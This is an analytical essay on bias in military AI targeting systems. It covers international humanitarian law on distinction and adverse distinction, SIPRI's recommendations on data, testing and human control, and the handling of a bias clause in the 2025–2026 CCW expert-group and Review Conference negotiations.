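One could reconcile the passages by asking what the user knew. An analyst who carelessly but honestly mistakes a hunter for a fighter has not chosen to attack a civilian, so this seems better described as a breach of Article 57 alone. An analyst who knows that the software regularly confuses hunters with fighters, and approves the strike anyway, comes closer to an indiscriminate attack. Article 51(4) prohibits such attacks, and the prohibition follows from the principle of distinction. The ICRC reasons similarly about autonomous weapons, comparing the use of one whose effects the user can't understand to "blind firing". Bruun and Bo say that a breach of distinction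 depends partly on whether the army took precautions, which points towards this solution, but they never say when a failure to take precautions also breaches distinction.

### Adverse distinction

IHL's closest equivalent to a rule against bias is the prohibition of adverse distinction, meaning discriminatory treatment on grounds such as race, religion, sex or "any other similar criteria". The prohibition appears in the Geneva Conventions, both Additional Protocols and customary law. Bruun and Bo interpret it as covering both direct and indirect discrimination. For example, a camp commander who denies food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation discriminates directly, while one who serves every prisoner the same meal, ignoring religious dietary rules, may discriminate indirectly.

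To decide when a difference in treatment is arbitrary, and therefore prohibited, Bruun and Bo use four criteria inspired by human rights law:

- The treatment is unfavourable to the people affected.
- Those people are in a relevantly similar situation to others whom the party treats better.
- The difference is based on an identifiable status or characteristic, such as gender, race or age.
- The difference has no objective and reasonable justification.

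The civilians near the ammunition store would probably meet the first two criteria, because those without phones face a greater risk than their neighbours, who are also civilians. The third is less certain. Lacking a phone is not a listed ground, but wealth is, and poverty may explain why some people have no phone. The fourth would probably decide the case. An army could argue that phone data were the only information available in time, but that argument would fail if the army had drone footage and ignored it.

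Only a rule against discrimination would distinguish a system that concentrates its errors on the poor from one that spreads them evenly. Suppose another system missed 9 of the 20 people with phones and 9 of the 20 without. It would also report 22 civilians, so a proportionality assessment would treat the two reports alike.

The prohibition clearly protects people in a party's power, such as prisoners and the inhabitants of occupied territory, but it is unsettled whether it also applies to targeting. Articles 48, 51 and 57 do not mention it. Lawyers who would extend it to attacks rely on a customary rule against adverse distinction in the application of IHL. SIPRI's endnotes cite French and Canadian military manuals that recognise this rule. Most states have not taken a position.

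Bruun and Bo argue that even if the prohibition does not apply, the duty of constant care requires states to prevent discriminatory effects in targeting. This argument works where a state can protect the neglected group without increasing the risk to others, because total harm then falls. It is less convincing where reducing one group's risk would raise another's, since Article 57 requires armies to minimise civilian harm but does not expressly require them to distribute that harm equally.

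### The objection to "mitigation"

Some lawyers think that reducing bias is too weak a goal. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, criticises phrases such as "bias mitigation", which appear in the states' 2024 working paper on bias and in national policies. International law prohibits discrimination outright and requires states to eliminate it. Kgomosotho argues that the term "mitigation" turns that prohibition into a matter of degree and replaces a duty to achieve a result with a duty to make an effort. A state could then keep using a discriminatory system as long as it was less biased than the previous one.

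The warning is fair as a point about treaty drafting. If a treaty required only "steps to mitigate bias", a state might cite its training courses and data audits to defend an unlawful attack. But Kgomosotho wrongly treats bias and discrimination as nearly the same thing. Under the test that Bruun and Bo use, a difference in treatment is arbitrary only if it lacks a reasonable justification. Kgomosotho also assumes that the ban on adverse distinction extends to the conduct of hostilities, which is the disputed point.

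A duty to eliminate all bias would also be impossible to meet with any system that makes mistakes, so in practice it would ban these systems. Some campaigners would welcome a ban, but they would need to argue for it directly. IHL does include some duties that are a matter of degree. Article 57 requires armies to avoid incidental civilian harm and in any event to minimise it, so "mitigation" suits that duty better than it suits the absolute prohibition on attacking civilians.

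Kgomosotho makes a stronger argument about "unintended engagements", a Pentagon term for the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. IHL can excuse a reasonable mistake by a commander who acted in good faith and took all feasible precautions. Kgomosotho objects that a machine's error is not a human mistake of this kind. The commander who relies on the machine can still be mistaken, but that excuse weakens once the error rate is known. If tests show that a munition fails to recognize one surrender in ten, a commander who launches it at people likely to surrender has accepted that risk in advance. A resulting death would not be an honest mistake, even if the error rate had previously been two in ten.

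## What can states do about bias, and what have they agreed?

Bruun and Bo accept in SIPRI's 2025 report that no army can buy a targeting system entirely free of bias, so they look for measures that reduce a system's bias or limit the harm it can do. They acknowledge that none of these measures is unique to bias, since lawyers and engineers already recommend good data, testing and human supervision for other reasons. Considering bias makes the measures more specific, for example by showing which people a test has to include.

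### Data from the right place

Bruun and Bo want developers to train a system on data that represent the place where the army will use it, including its religious minorities, family structures and dialects. They prefer recent data from the conflict itself to large general collections. Smaller, local datasets may also make biases easier for users to notice.

The main drawback is surveillance. Somebody has to collect facial images, phone records and data on the daily movements of the people who live there, and some of SIPRI's experts warned about the loss of privacy.

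This burden falls most heavily on small groups. Suppose an army wants to know how often a detector misses people from a minority that makes up 1 per cent of the population. If it tests the detector on 10,000 random residents, about 100 will belong to the minority. If the detector misses 10 of those, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 17 per cent. Narrowing that range to 8 to 12 per cent takes about 1,000 members of the minority. To find them, the army needs either 100,000 random residents or a list of who belongs to the minority, and such a list is dangerous in a war.

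The extra records could also worsen misidentification. Movement data that help software count a minority's civilians might also help it find "suspicious" patterns among them. An army that collects such data ought to have a rule that keeps the two uses apart, but Bruun and Bo don't propose one.

Some groups can be represented in datasets less intrusively. Students played the wheelchair users in Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau's street dataset, so nobody had to observe actual wheelchair users. This method would not work for data such as a district's phone records.

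Developers also have to know where the army will use the system. Private firms build many military systems on foundation models, large general-purpose models adaptable to particular tasks. The firm that trained such a model probably did not plan for its use in war or in a particular district. Later training on local data may not remove all the associations the model has already learned.

Bruun and Bo see weapons reviews as a good opportunity to check the data. Reviewers could test whether a system's outputs differ between demographic groups, or require training data from several settings. However, a test measures the system's performance on one population at one time, so the army would have to repeat it whenever the contractor changes the code or the population changes, for example because more people become disabled during a war.

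### Access to the data

Data transparency means users can inspect the training data, or at least learn what the data contain. The experts SIPRI consulted wanted operators to know what the data represented, how developers labelled the data and trained the system, and how the system performed in tests. The same information would help investigators explain a harmful strike and establish who was responsible.

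Firms often treat this information as a trade secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it is unclear how many governments would do the same. A state that followed this rule strictly would probably have to do without many commercial foundation models.

Some technical experts also told SIPRI that nobody can adequately audit systems based on machine learning, because their workings are too opaque. This opacity makes it very hard to explain why a system flagged a particular man, but it is less of an obstacle to measuring bias. If the contract allowed independent tests, a buyer could test a detector on labelled pictures, as Li and colleagues did, even if the seller kept the training data secret.

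Access to the training data is still useful because it suggests what to test. A buyer who learns that the pictures include no wheelchair users knows to test how well the detector handles wheelchair users, which the buyer may not otherwise think to do.

### Keeping people in control

Bruun and Bo warn that technical fixes are not enough and consider human control and judgement during an attack one of the most critical measures. With autonomous weapon systems (AWS), people exercise this control mainly by deciding beforehand where a weapon may operate and what it may attack. Most of the consulted experts would keep AWS out of populated areas and use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. This would rule out autonomous attacks on people and on houses that military officers have taken over.

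The two limits protect against different errors. Restricting the targets mainly reduces misidentification, because the weapon no longer has to interpret behaviour. It doesn't protect overlooked civilians near a lawful target, such as families without phones beside an ammunition store. Restricting the location does protect them, but on its own it would still allow a munition to mistake a herder in the desert for a fighter.

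An army that accepted these two limits would give up autonomous attacks in many of the places where it fights, because fighters often operate in towns and use ordinary buildings. Some risks would also remain. Displaced people can move into an area after the army has classified it as unpopulated, and workshop participants warned that even software for finding weapons depots could embed cultural assumptions about buildings.

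With decision support systems (DSS), control depends on the people who review the output. Bruun and Bo want several layers of verification, including checks against sources other than the system. These checks take time, although saving time is one of the main reasons to buy a DSS.

The prepaid-phone example shows how long proper review can take. After the developers added night travel as a second condition, the system flagged 424 people, 360 of them civilians. If an analyst spent 20 seconds on each person, as reviewers of Lavender reportedly did, the list would take less than two and a half hours. At half an hour each, it would take 212 hours, or more than five working weeks. Checking all 10,000 residents at that rate would take 5,000 hours, so a DSS can still save a lot of work when people check its output properly, though less than when they rush.

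The extra time helps little if the second source repeats the first one's mistake. An analyst would learn more about a migrant worker from a factory's shift rota than from another sign that many migrant workers share. The army also needs a separate estimate of who is present, to account for people the software missed.

### Training and diverse teams

Bruun and Bo propose training weapons reviewers, operators and commanders to recognise the types of bias and when it is most likely. They leave open whether this would overburden users in fast-moving operations. It probably would if armies relied on operators to find the bias. An operator with 20 seconds to check a name cannot work out that the training data came mostly from one heavily watched valley. The training is likely to be more useful to the people who buy the system or set the rules for its use.

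They also recommend diverse development teams, with gender and cultural advisers who know the area where the system will be used. Someone from the region could tell a labeller that men there often bring rifles to weddings, so that the labeller doesn't mark them as hostile. SIPRI's report warns that diversity can be just for show if recruits have no power to change anything. It offers no evidence of how much training or diversity reduces a system's errors, so a state should not accept them as substitutes for test results.

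### Three recommendations, and a sequel on procurement

Bruun and Bo end with three recommendations to states:

- Develop the expertise to deal with bias when procuring military AI, for example by hiring specialists and by routinely mapping the sources of bias.
- State what IHL requires, including how users should account for bias when they verify targets and estimate civilian harm, and whether the ban on adverse distinction applies to targeting.
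- Use the risks of bias to decide where and against whom AWS may operate, and what checks the users of DSS must make.

A state can follow the first recommendation on its own. It also has the most influence over a supplier during procurement, because it can still refuse to buy. A contract could require the supplier to report error rates for specified groups and let the army run its own tests.

A further SIPRI report, in 2026, addressed procurement. Netta Goussac, one of its authors, presented the findings in Geneva on 3 March, at an event SIPRI organised with Canada's Department of National Defence. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the report examines how states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster. It urges them to use these changes to implement their legal obligations and their commitments on responsible AI. The advice is sensible, but a ministry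 rewriting its rules to save time may be tempted to shorten testing.

The second recommendation costs little money, but states have a reason to avoid it, since others could judge them by a published standard. The national policies that SIPRI cites are vaguer. In a January 2023 directive, the Pentagon promised to minimise unintended bias, and in a June 2022 defence policy paper, Britain called discriminatory outcomes from biased algorithms or skewed data a particular concern. Neither statement specifies which groups a contractor should test or how large a difference is unacceptable. Either government could also change its policy without anyone else's agreement.

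### Is reducing bias enough?

Bode argues that bias is a social as well as a technical problem, so better software cannot solve all of it. SIPRI largely agrees, since it traces bias to society in both of its texts. But most of SIPRI's measures concern AI systems and their users, and would not prevent every unfair decision about where to deploy those systems.

Ishmael Bhila, who has written with Bode about bias in DSS, wants the law to prevent bias, not just reduce it. This demand is more practical if it means keeping biased systems away from certain decisions, as the experts' limits on AWS would do, because no developer can comply with a rule that every system must be free of bias.

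Acheson went further at SIPRI's UN event in October 2025, questioning whether armed forces should put AI into their systems at all. Acheson argued that AI not only reproduces human bias but amplifies it. This is plausible because of the scale at which software operates, but an army can also test a program on thousands of cases and sometimes correct the errors it finds.

Contrary to Acheson, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce humanitarian harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Deciding who is right would require comparing the errors that software and soldiers make on the same task, for each group of people. SIPRI's report contains no such comparison.

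Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, argues in *Box IV* (2026) that nobody can eliminate bias and that states should therefore prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. SIPRI agrees that bias cannot be eliminated, but the case for a ban needs a further argument, because soldiers are biased too. One possible argument is that a soldier who sees a man ignore a warning may realise that he is deaf, whereas a weapon acts on what its developers trained it to detect.

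The proposed ban resembles the limits that most of SIPRI's experts favoured, but is weaker in one respect. A ban on targeting people would still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a house it mistook for a command post, which those experts would rule out. The ban also would not cover decision support systems (DSS), so a biased profile could still put a civilian on a list for a pilot to attack.

### The clause on bias in Geneva

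States have discussed bias in AWS mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In August 2025 SIPRI complained that the outcome documents of such meetings did not reflect the issue. The GGE chair's evolving draft of elements for a possible instrument, known as the rolling text, has since included a clause on bias. SIPRI's research is not necessarily the reason, since a GGE draft had already named social biases in 2021, three years before SIPRI's first paper.

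The *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) calls for states to take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", including bias in datasets. A separate clause applies the same words to automation bias. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026), the previous version of the bias clause called for states to "detect, correct or mitigate" bias and referred to AI models.

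The new wording is stricter in one way, because the old "or" let a state choose mitigation alone. But the removal of "detect" matters, because outsiders can check whether a state tested a weapon on different groups much more easily than whether it prevented bias "as much as possible". Most of SIPRI's measures also depend on finding the bias first.

The December text applies only to AWS, so it doesn't address the particular risk that DSS will overlook civilians. It comes closer to the limits on AWS that SIPRI's experts wanted, suggesting that states confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". This seems to exclude attacks on people, but not on a house that officers use as a command post. Like the bias clause, it says only what states "should" do.

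Another problem is that the section containing the bias clause opens with the statement that states should take the listed measures "in addition to their legal obligations". This suggests that the law does not already require states to deal with bias. Bruun and Bo argue that doing so may already be part of the duty of constant care.

Two campaign groups asked for these words to be deleted. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) pointed out that weapons reviews, which are on the same list, are already a legal obligation for many states. It also objected to giving these measures less weight than the rest of the text. Stop Killer Robots made the same request in March.

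Their objection is sound. A government that had never tested its weapons for bias could cite the phrase as evidence that states considered such tests voluntary. Its critics could reply that the list also includes weapons reviews, so being on the list does not make a measure optional. It would be better to remove the ambiguity than to rely on this reply.

The December text said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing on 3 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall", and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. If Bruun and Bo are right about the duty of constant care, the December clause on bias also risked weakening existing obligations.

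Armenia's delegate welcomed a safeguard against bias that day and hoped it would remain, so it was still in the draft. The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, the chair, later told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the report contained a "broad range of risk mitigation measures", but he did not mention bias. Austria complained at the same meeting about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes by a few delegations. The safeguard probably survived in some form, though not necessarily with its December wording.

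### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE's report created no new law. AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The decision on whether to negotiate lay with the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who held a Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November.

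States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but not to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By his account, at about two in the morning on the last night, the proposal still instructed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that states failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

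Work on drafting rules for autonomous weapons will continue until 2028, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The expert group is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Because the group works by consensus, any state can block a stronger clause on bias. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of human control. The United States has distinguished between intended and unintended bias, so it may resist a clause that covers both. Løvold concludes that states wanting to protect people from these weapons will have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Those rules could include a stricter clause on bias, but they would not bind a military power that refused to join.
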